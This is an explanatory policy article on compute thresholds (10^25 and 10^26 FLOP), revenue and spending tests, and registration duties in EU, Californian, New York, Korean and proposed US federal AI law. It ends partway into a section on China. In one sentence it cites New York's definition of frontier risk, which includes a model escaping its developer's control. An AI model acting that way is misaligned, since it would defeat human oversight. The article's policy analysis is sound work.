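# Compute and registration thresholds in AI law: do they protect incumbents or guard against frontier risk?

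## What training compute is and what a threshold or a registration duty does

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several governments now decide which models to oversee most closely by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), while California and New York set theirs at 10^26. New York has also added a registration duty, which requires the largest developers to file identifying information with a state office, but they do not need the office's approval to build or release models.

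Supporters say the threshold protects the public by putting the strictest duties on the few companies whose systems might help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a crippling cyberattack, while sparing everyone else that burden. Critics say it protects the leading companies from competition. Townhall's *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (2026), an opinion piece published in September during a heated debate over federal rules, warned of "permanently protected incumbents" and of challengers "buried beneath paperwork". How well either description fits depends on what the threshold measures and what a company must do after crossing it.

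### Counting operations

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers feed the model text in small pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one, and keep adjusting the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better. They do this through arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding numbers in a format called floating point. One such operation is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

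For the commonest kind of model, anyone who knows two figures can estimate the total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on the subject, in which the European Commission (2025) gives the formula

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The reasoning behind the 6 appears in an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The computer then works backwards to find out how each parameter should change, and that costs about twice as much again, or four operations. The sum is six for every parameter and every token. The shortcut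 ignores attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another, because in the models that paper covers it typically took less than a tenth of the total.

Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024 for anyone to download. As Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reported, it has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

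6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The team reports the same total, which is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the threshold in California and New York. The model therefore falls in the EU's top category but doesn't count as a frontier model under either state's law.

Training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as model size, so commentators are imprecise when they describe these laws, as they often do, as rules about model size. One of the Commission's worked examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text. Size is even more misleading for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. *ÜberWeb* (2026), which estimates the compute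 of several open models, explains that for these models P should include only the parameters active for a given token. A model with a trillion parameters, 40 billion of them active, trained on as much text as Llama would be more than twice Llama's size but would need about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

People also often confuse FLOP, a total number of operations, with FLOP per second, the speed of a chip. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. At that rate, a developer would reach the European threshold with about 53,000 chips in a week or about 1,000 chips in a year,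 and the law would treat the two runs alike.

Real chips run well below their theoretical speed. For most of its training run, Meta used 16,384 newer chips, each managing about 400 trillion operations a second, or about 41% of the maximum. Dividing 3.8 × 10^25 by their combined speed gives roughly 67 days of continuous work, though the Llama team counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch. The Commission also lets developers calculate compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. This helps where the first formula does not fit, as with many image generators.

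Lawmakers still have to decide which operations count toward the total. The Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (later and usually smaller rounds of training) and the generation of artificial training text that isn't publicly available. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count. Safety tests and failed experiments don't count. Neither does the compute used to train a larger "parent" model from which the new one learns, a technique called distillation. Because of that last exclusion, a developer can pass on some of the ability of a model trained with a lot of compute to a smaller one that stays below the threshold.

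New York also counts the compute used for fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler proposed counting only the main training run, because later rounds usually added around 1% when they wrote, and because many different companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, which makes repeated measurement impractical. The Commission asks only for estimates accurate to within 30%. These details don't affect the status of Llama 3.1 405B, which is far from both thresholds, but they could determine whether a model close to a threshold falls above or below it.

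### The trigger and the duty

An AI law needs a rule to avoid putting the same obligations on a student's homework project and on a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that Governor Gavin Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever is above it. They note that such thresholds are common. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face extra supervision from the Federal Reserve. Businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue are exempt from some record-keeping under federal labour law. The EU puts heavier duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

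All such thresholds are somewhat crude, because most risks rise gradually but the legal duties begin all at once. One practical advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists or count its users until it has some. It is harder to determine whether models trained with more compute are also more dangerous.

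The trigger determines who is covered, and legislators decide separately what those developers must do. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 72 hours. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and must also register and write, publish and follow a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risk. Legislators could double these duties without changing the 10^26 threshold, or replace the threshold with a test of what the model can do and leave the duties as they are.

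Some complaints about thresholds are therefore about different parts of the law. People who object to the cost are objecting to the duties, whereas those who find 10^26 arbitrary are objecting to the trigger, and cheaper paperwork would not address their complaint. Heim and Koessler deliberately separate the two. They want compute to serve as an initial filter that brings a model to the regulator's attention, and the safeguards to depend on a closer evaluation of the model.

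### From publishing to prohibition

The duties that a threshold triggers range from very light to absolute, and the lightest is publication. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires certain developers to post a safety framework on their websites and a report before they release a new frontier model, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The law also requires developers to send risk assessments and incident reports to a state office, so a single statute can impose both lighter and heavier duties.

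Notification means telling the government that a particular model exists or is being developed. In the EU, a company developing a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, the top category in the AI Act, must notify the European Commission. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this duty applies even if the company releases the model under an open-source licence. When these rules began to apply on 2 August 2025, the Commission expected companies already training such models to notify it within two weeks.

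A registration duty requires a company to keep its details on file with the government. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of the Act that sets out the duty, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the office's running costs. The statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The section gives the office no power to turn a developer away because its model looks dangerous. Failing to file, or to correct false information, can bring a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue.

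*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a critical commentary by amuse on X, describes two levels of outside audit in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Large developers would face a yearly check on whether they follow their own published framework. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain an independent verification organization, a private assessor that judges whether the framework is good enough. The difference is considerable, because a company can fully comply with a framework that is too weak.

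A licence is permission that an authority can refuse. Neither the EU nor California nor New York requires one before a developer releases a frontier model. Representative Josh Gottheimer has called for mandatory government review of the most advanced models, which would amount to licensing if the reviewing agency could refuse permission. The Civil Aeronautics Board had that power over American airlines for about 40 years and, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in that time.

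The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes beyond licensing to prohibition. Bans need more precise definitions than reporting rules do. Lorica (2026) makes this point in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* about related proposals to stop AI systems from improving themselves, asking whether a ban would cover an engineer who uses a coding assistant to tidy up a training program.

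Many arguments about thresholds confuse one of these duties with another. Under current laws, the heaviest duties fall on developers above the line, such as Anthropic, and the frontier statutes in California and New York place no duties on a startup that stays below it. A Townhall writer on regulatory capture predicts that if Congress creates an approval process keyed to model size, "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not." That would be a fair worry about a licence for which only giants could qualify, but it doesn't describe the current laws. The EU does place basic obligations, such as complying with copyright law, on any developer of a general-purpose model, which the European Commission generally takes to mean one trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, images or video. The duties for systemic risk are additional. Officials can use a register of owners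 and telephone numbers to find out whom to call, but not whether a model can design a pathogen, so supporters can make the opposite mistake when they speak of a register as if it could stop a dangerous release.

One kind of rule can also have the effect of another in practice. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Department of Commerce would license the assessors, not the models. Yet amuse on X argues that a shortage of qualified assessors could work like a ban, much as bridges would go unbuilt if only three firms inspected them and each visit took nine months. This is a better objection than the claim that the bill licenses models, but it is a prediction about a market that does not exist yet. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would examine that market every year for barriers to entry.

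### Incumbents, capture and frontier risk

In this debate, an incumbent is a company already among the leading developers of frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules to serve the companies they regulate. It can keep rivals out by making the rules too heavy for newcomers, or weaken the duties so that they are too light for everyone. These two forms of capture call for different evidence.

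Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* offers the American meat industry as a model. The big Chicago packers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to their products. When Congress extended inspection in 1906, their main dispute was over who would pay. They won, and taxpayers kept funding the inspectors. The extension also brought smaller competitors under the same requirements. This history gives little evidence about whether the meat became safer. A rule can both protect the public and favour the largest firms, so evidence of one effect does not rule out the other.

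Frontier risk is the danger of very large harm from the most advanced models. New York's statute defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The statute lists the ways this might happen. A model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it. Or it could escape the control of its developer or user. Harms from biased hiring tools and false medical advice fall outside this definition. The EU's approach is broader, because the European Commission counts risks to fundamental rights as systemic, alongside risks to safety and loss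 of control.

People who see thresholds as a guard against frontier risk, including Heim and Koessler, argue that training compute is the best filter now available for finding the few models that could do such harm while leaving small companies and academics alone. Those who see thresholds as protection for incumbents argue that audits, filings and approvals are fixed costs that a giant can absorb and a challenger cannot, so the rules preserve the lead of the companies they are supposed to restrain. A third group wants the law to use a different trigger, either instead of training compute or in addition to it. Bommasani and colleagues advise against using compute alone, and Lorica would rather apply existing laws to the uses of AI, sector by sector. California's legislators left some room for this third view when they passed their own threshold in *California SB 53* (2025). They acknowledged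 in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

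## Where laws have drawn the line and how the numbers were chosen

The 10^26 threshold in California's law comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Officials meant the figure as a stopgap, and it was two years old when California's legislators adopted it. Later American laws and bills repeat it almost word for word. The European Union finished negotiating its own law a few weeks after Biden's order and chose a number ten times lower.

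### Two numbers from late 2023

Biden's order required the Department of Commerce to collect reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Integer operations are arithmetic on whole numbers, which some chips use instead of floating point. The companies had to describe their training plans, their protections against theft and the results of their safety tests. A separate threshold applied to computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, which is fast enough to reach 10^26 in about eleven and a half days. Both thresholds were to apply only until Commerce worked out better technical conditions. The department had proposed a permanent reporting rule but not finalised it when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

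The order does not explain the 10^26 figure, but the reason is fairly easy to infer from the models that existed at the time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 operations. The threshold was about five times higher, so it would require reports on the next generation of models but not the current one. Nobody could have tested a 10^26 model for danger, because no company was known to have built one.

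The order also set a much lower line, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. This number did reflect concern about a particular harm, since even a fairly small model of genes and proteins might help someone design a pathogen. It was still a judgement rather than a measured cut-off, and later American laws dropped it. Those laws cover only foundation models, which New York's statute and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) define as models trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A specialised biology model falls outside that definition however much compute its developer used.

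The EU's negotiators reached agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act puts a general-purpose model in the top category if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. When the developer notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, which the Commission can accept or reject. The Commission can also put a model below 10^25 FLOP in the category, based on criteria such as its benchmark results and number of business users. The California and New York statutes allow no such adjustments because 10^26 is part of the definition itself.

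Developers in the EU's top category must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and protect them against theft. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine developers for breaches since 2 August 2026.

In questions and answers published after the political deal, the Commission explained that the 10^25 threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and that nobody yet understood the capabilities of such models well enough. So officials fitted the number to two products. Their reasoning was precautionary, and they did not claim that anyone had found GPT-4 capable of causing a catastrophe. That is a respectable reason to scrutinize the leading models, but it doesn't justify choosing 10^25 over, say,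 5 × 10^24. In the Act's preamble, lawmakers partly concede this by calling the figure an initial threshold, to be adjusted as methods and hardware improve.

US and EU officials were therefore looking at the same handful of models. The Biden administration set its threshold above them, and the EU set its threshold just below. The choice of whether to cover those models probably explains the tenfold gap between the thresholds better than any disagreement about which models are dangerous.

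The EU's lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, came later and has a different purpose, which is to indicate when a model counts as general-purpose and its developer takes on the basic duties. The Act does not fix that point. Its preamble suggests only that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, would qualify. The Commission turned this into a compute figure in its guidelines of July 2025, after proposing 10^22 in a draft that April. By the Commission's formula, training a model of a billion parameters would reach 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, so a model that is now six years old exceeds the threshold. The number is a rough marker of how broad a model's abilities are, and it had little to do with danger or the size of the largest models.

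### How 10^26 spread to the states and South Korea

California's SB 1047 brought the American threshold of 10^26 operations into a state legislature in February 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's first version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained at that scale, so coverage would have depended on ability as well as compute. Legislators later dropped the ability clause and added a cost test. The final bill covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

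At 2024 prices, the bill's compute and cost tests were close together. At the speed Meta's chips reached in training Llama 3.1, a developer would need about 69 million chip-hours to reach 10^26 operations, which would cost about $139 million at $2 an hour. If the price fell below about $1.44 an hour, the same run would cost less than $100 million and the bill would not cover it. The cost test would thus have exempted some developers as computing got cheaper, whether or not their models were any safer.

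Developers who met both thresholds would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire outside auditors every year. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models.

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024 without a compute threshold and left the government to set one by decree. The decree matches the American figure, at 10^26 operations or more. It also requires that the system use the most advanced technology and be capable of affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights widely and seriously. Operators of such systems must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for handling safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry. The law took effect on 22 January 2026. Its extra conditions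 bring it closer to a test of danger than any American statute, but they also give the ministry considerable discretion.

When California tried again with SB 53 in 2025, its legislators kept the 10^26 threshold but replaced the cost test with a revenue test. The law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the safety framework and risk assessments only from frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. No existing model had reached 10^26 when the threshold was first chosen, but Epoch AI estimates that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, passed it in early 2025 with Grok 3, so the same threshold came to cover some of the leading models but not others.

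The $500 million sales test is a reasonable way to spare small companies, though it provides no evidence about risk. A company's sales affect whether it can afford lawyers and safety staff, but a model can help with a cyberattack just as well if its developer has few customers.

New York is the clearest example of legislators replacing one second test, spending on compute, with another, revenue. The version of the RAISE Act passed in June 2025 defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The March 2026 amendment replaced the whole article with one close to California's. The new article uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California and exempts universities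 in the state when they do academic research, as well as Empire AI, a publicly backed computing consortium. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Spending on compute is at least a rough guide to how large a model a company can build. Revenue is a poorer guide, because investors can pay for a training run years before the company has any sales. In its own findings, the legislature called for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", and by that standard the earlier test, based on compute spending, was better.

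Illinois and Utah have followed the same pattern. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan groups Illinois's SB 315 with SB 53 and RAISE as closely related frontier-safety statutes. Utah's HB 286 also combined a compute threshold of 10^26 with revenue of at least $500 million for the heaviest duties. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the Utah bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, after a White House office had written that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

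### Congress adds a spending test

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published two federal texts seven weeks apart in the summer of 2026. Both set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations and count later fine-tuning toward the total, but they apply different criteria to the company.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft from June, set two revenue thresholds. A company that had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would have counted as a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had earned more than $50 million in the previous calendar year. If they had earned more than $500 million, the same threshold as in California and New York, the company would have been a large frontier developer and would have had to publish a safety framework and hire a licensed assessor to judge it.

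This meant that a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no sales could have trained the largest model in the world and had no obligations. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the Canary Institute's blog, calls this gap the "Ilya loophole", after OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. His later company, Safe Superintelligence, had a valuation of $32 billion and a website of about 320 words, according to the commentary.

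The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which followed on 23 July, removed the revenue floor from the base tier and added spending tests to the tiers above it. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 is a frontier developer. Frontier developers have much the same duties as in New York's lighter tier, but report safety incidents to the Commerce Department. A large frontier developer is one that, over the previous 36 months, also had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit of its compliance with that framework, and register. The very large tier, for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, adds the independent verification organization, which must report at least every six months. The Canary commentary estimates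 that roughly five companies fall in this tier.

The bill counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, regardless of how it is accounted for. The list does not include the cost of running finished models for customers, which can be very large for a popular service.

The revenue threshold fell from $500 million in one calendar year in the June draft to $50 million over three years in the July bill, an average of less than $17 million a year. Which developers count as large now depends mostly on their spending. A laboratory that earns $100 million a year and has spent $3 billion on AI since 2023 would be large under the FRONTIER Act but not under the laws of California or New York. A retailer with $10 billion in yearly sales that spent $300 million training a model with just over 10^26 operations would be large in both states but only a base-tier developer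 under the federal bill. If the aim is to find the companies most likely to build the most capable systems, the federal test classifies both companies better.

The bill's tiers depend on compute, revenue and spending. A model's abilities matter only afterwards, when the developer assesses its own risks. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) incorrectly reported that the bill would set obligations according to what a system can do. The clause that allows officials to raise the thresholds states their aim, which is to cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. But nothing in the definitions shows why $1 billion or $10 billion would achieve that aim, and the round figures suggest that the drafters were sorting companies by size.

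Another bill from the same day, the AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, has no FLOP threshold. It would cover systems whose training compute cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, if the operator also earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill revives the cost test from SB 1047 and adds the strictest revenue test of all, since the money must come from that one system.

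None of these federal texts is law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Then the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would leave stricter state laws in force. She had still not published the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) add in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The tiers described here come from the July text. If the House and Senate do not pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses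 and its supporters must reintroduce it.

### The lines side by side

| Law or bill | Training compute | Further tests | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26; more than 10^23 for biological data | None | Reports to the Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10^25 for the top category; more than 10^23 as a guide for basic duties | None, but developers can contest the top category and the Commission can add smaller models | Top category: notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force; duties for these models since August 2025 |
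| California SB 1047 (2024) | More than 10^26 | Training compute worth more than $100 million | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly audit | Vetoed September 2024 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act and decree | At least 10^26 | Most advanced technology; wide and serious potential effects | Risk management, incident handling, results sent to the ministry | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 | Heavier tier: more than $500 million yearly revenue | Base: model and incident reports. Heavier: safety framework, risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
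| New York RAISE Act (as amended 2026) | More than 10^26 | Heavier tier: more than $500 million yearly revenue | As in California, plus registration for the heavier tier | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | More than 10^26 | Base: more than $50 million yearly revenue. Heavier: more than $500 million | Base: model and incident reports. Heavier: safety framework, licensed assessor | Draft; its frontier rules became the FRONTIER Act |
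| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months. Large: more than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending. Very large: more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Base: model and incident reports. Large: framework, audit, registration. Very large: independent verification organization | Not passed; Trahan is revising it |

### Four developers

A start-up that has trained a language model with 2 × 10^24 operations has used a fiftieth of the American threshold of 10^26. Every tier in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act applies only to developers above that threshold, so the start-up has no duties under any of them. This would be true even if it brought in a billion dollars, because revenue matters only after a developer has crossed the compute threshold. Korea's safety duties do not apply to it either. If it offers the model in the EU, it has only the basic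 duties there, which include publishing a summary of its training data.

Suppose a laboratory in Paris trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. The EU presumes that this model carries systemic risk, so the laboratory has the duties of the top category unless it can show that the model is an exception. Neither the American laws nor the Korean decree applies to the model. The same would be true of a San Francisco company that sold an identical model in Europe, because the duties depend on where the model is sold, not on the developer's nationality. Whether the EU's threshold is prudent or too strict depends on whether a model of roughly GPT-4's scale can still do exceptional harm. The EU's legislators made that judgment in 2023, when such models were the best in the world.

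The laws differ most in how they treat a laboratory that has spent $2 billion of its investors' money, has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has almost no revenue. In the EU, it is in the top category if it brings the model to market there, regardless of its revenue. SB 1047 would have covered it in full, because the training run alone would have cost about $280 million at $2 per chip-hour. It would also have been a large developer under New York's original Act. Under New York's amended Act and California's SB 53, it is an ordinary frontier developer with light duties. The June draft in Congress would have left it out, as would the AI Kill Switch Act.

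New York and California both place light duties on frontier laboratories without revenue, but neither statute fines them for ignoring those duties. The civil penalties in both statutes apply only to large frontier developers. In New York, they are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million after that.

The FRONTIER Act would close part of this gap. The laboratory meets the $1 billion spending test but not the revenue test, so it stays in the base tier, where it could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend its model on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that covers frontier developers of every tier. But the Secretary might not be warned of the risk. Only the independent verification organizations must refer such a risk to the department, within 72 hours, and they work for very large developers.

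The Canary commentary seems too hopeful in considering the loophole fixed and expecting the public to learn what Safe Superintelligence has been doing. A base-tier developer must publish its report before or when it deploys a model, and the U.S. House of Representatives text defines deployment as making the model available to a third party. A laboratory that trains a very capable model and keeps it for its own researchers would therefore not have to publish a report. Large developers would have to register and send the department regular summaries of the risks from such internal use, but this laboratory is not a large developer. It could remain silent until something went wrong badly enough to count as an incident. The commentary recommends extending the register to the base tier, which would at least let officials know that the laboratory exists.

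The revenue tests exempt a well-funded challenger with no customers yet, the kind of company that critics expect the rules to crush. The tests also weaken the claim that the laws follow danger, since the exempt model may be as capable as any that the market leaders sell. The exemption would end at different points under different laws. The FRONTIER Act would require a framework, an audit and a registration within 90 days of the challenger earning more than $50 million over three years, or a year after the Act became law if that came later. In California and New York, the exemption could last until the challenger's sales passed $500 million in a single year.

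A leading company with a model trained with 10^27 operations, $20 billion in yearly revenue and even higher AI spending is in the highest tier under every threshold in the table. Changing any of the numbers by a factor of two or three would not move it out of that tier, so the exact thresholds matter mostly to the developers just behind it.

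## What developers must register or report, and what governments have learned from it

The proposal that developers of the largest AI models register with a government, so that officials would know who was building what, predates the American and European compute thresholds. Outside China, the registration duties now in law or before Congress require much less than the original proposal did. Much of what the public knows about accidents with frontier models came from the companies, the victims and independent researchers.

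### The proposal for a national registry

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly) argued for registration in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. At the time, officials knew only what companies chose to disclose about such models, and even the companies could only guess what their rivals were building. Hadfield, a law professor, had been an independent policy adviser to OpenAI since 2018.

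Under the proposal, a developer whose model slightly exceeded GPT-4 in size and capability would report the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office. The developer would keep the model and the data, and the office would protect trade secrets. Deploying an unregistered model or using its services would be illegal, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration.

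The government would learn who was responsible for each model, which would help it enforce existing laws, such as export controls and restrictions on biological weapons. Its staff would also build expertise before anyone had to write stricter rules. Hadfield and colleagues also expected registration to separate scrupulous developers from those who evade even a light requirement and so deserve a closer look. That argument is weaker, because officials cannot tell from a registry who has failed to register, and customers who ask for proof of registration can expose an unregistered model only if its developer sells it.

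*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, 2024) sets out a detailed proposal for a registry. Developers would report information including training compute, security measures and safety test results, and would check their entries twice a year. Those who failed to comply would be fined a percentage of their annual turnover. The proposal excludes licensing and mandatory standards.

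Proposals for AI registration took their precedents from other industries. The EU's chemicals law requires companies to register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. Like training compute, tonnage measures amount rather than harm. But the same law requires special authorization for the most worrying substances, and American laboratories that register to handle dangerous pathogens also face inspections and background checks. In several of these industries, registration is one part of a stricter system, which gives some support to critics who fear that registries turn into licences.

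The 2023 proposal already gave officials one narrow power of refusal. They could strike a developer off the register for inadequate or deceptive disclosure, which would take its product off the market because nobody could lawfully use an unregistered model. They could not remove a model that its developer had honestly described as dangerous. Hadfield and colleagues also called registration a foundation for licensing wherever lawmakers might later want it.

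### New York's register and its federal copy

New York's register will cover companies rather than models. Section 1428 requires each large frontier developer to provide names, addresses, owners and three contacts, the first of whom must answer inquiries from the state. It does not require a model's name, training compute or test results. The office that runs the register can require more information, including these details, but does not have to.

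The most revealing part of the filing is probably the list of owners. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must name only holders of 50% or more. Wright (2026) reports in *AI Round-Up* that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public. After that, their filings might name no owners. Little information would be lost, because federal securities rules already require public disclosure of most holders of more than 5% of a listed company.

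Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a frontier model changes owners or the information changes materially. They also share the cost of administering the whole frontier law, including handling safety reports. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details.

Section 4(k) of the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill from July 2026, would copy most of this. The U.S. House text requires the same four kinds of information, in nearly the same words, but it also requires annual renewal and limits developers' fees to the cost of the register. The Commerce Department would publish a list of filers.

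The federal bill's penalty for not filing would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. The drafting leaves some doubt about that figure, because another clause sets a penalty of up to $1 million a day for violating any part of section 4, which includes the registration duty. A court would probably apply the specific penalty over the general one, but the general one could be a hundred times larger, so the conflict is worth resolving before a vote.

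Both duties amount to registration rather than licensing, although a large frontier developer may not work on a frontier model without a current statement on file. The company can always meet this condition by submitting accurate information and paying its share, and neither text lists any ground on which officials could reject a complete filing. Under the federal bill, the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction to enforce section 4, which might halt the work of a developer that refused to register, but the developer could end the dispute by filing. Officials would learn little about frontier risk from either registry without the safety reports that the same laws require.

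### Notice to the European Commission

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission of each model that meets the condition for the top category. The European Commission's *Article 52*, an online text of the provision with amendments up to 27 July 2026, allows two weeks from the day the model meets the condition or the day "it becomes known that it will be met". A model is presumed to meet the condition if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Developers can estimate compute in advance, so the second date often comes before the model is finished. The Commission should therefore hear about some models while they are still in training, which neither American register would achieve.

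A developer that wants an exception must show in its notification that the model's specific characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk. The Commission can add a smaller model to the category on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission may designate the model when it finds out.

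The article does not require developers to wait for a response before releasing a model, so this is not a licence. The Commission can step in after release. According to the law firm WSGR, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can in serious cases ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Safety agencies treat cars and toys similarly, letting manufacturers sell first and acting if they find a danger.

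Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Sixteen months after the duty to notify began, neither the list nor a count of notifications appears to be public. The article lets the Commission protect trade secrets, which could justify leaving out how a developer built its model, but hardly the names of products that companies advertise on their own websites. Without the list, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has failed to notify, won an exception or complied in private.

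### China's filing as a gate

China's filing system works most like a licence, although the word "filing" suggests routine paperwork. Since 15 August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The rules have no compute threshold.

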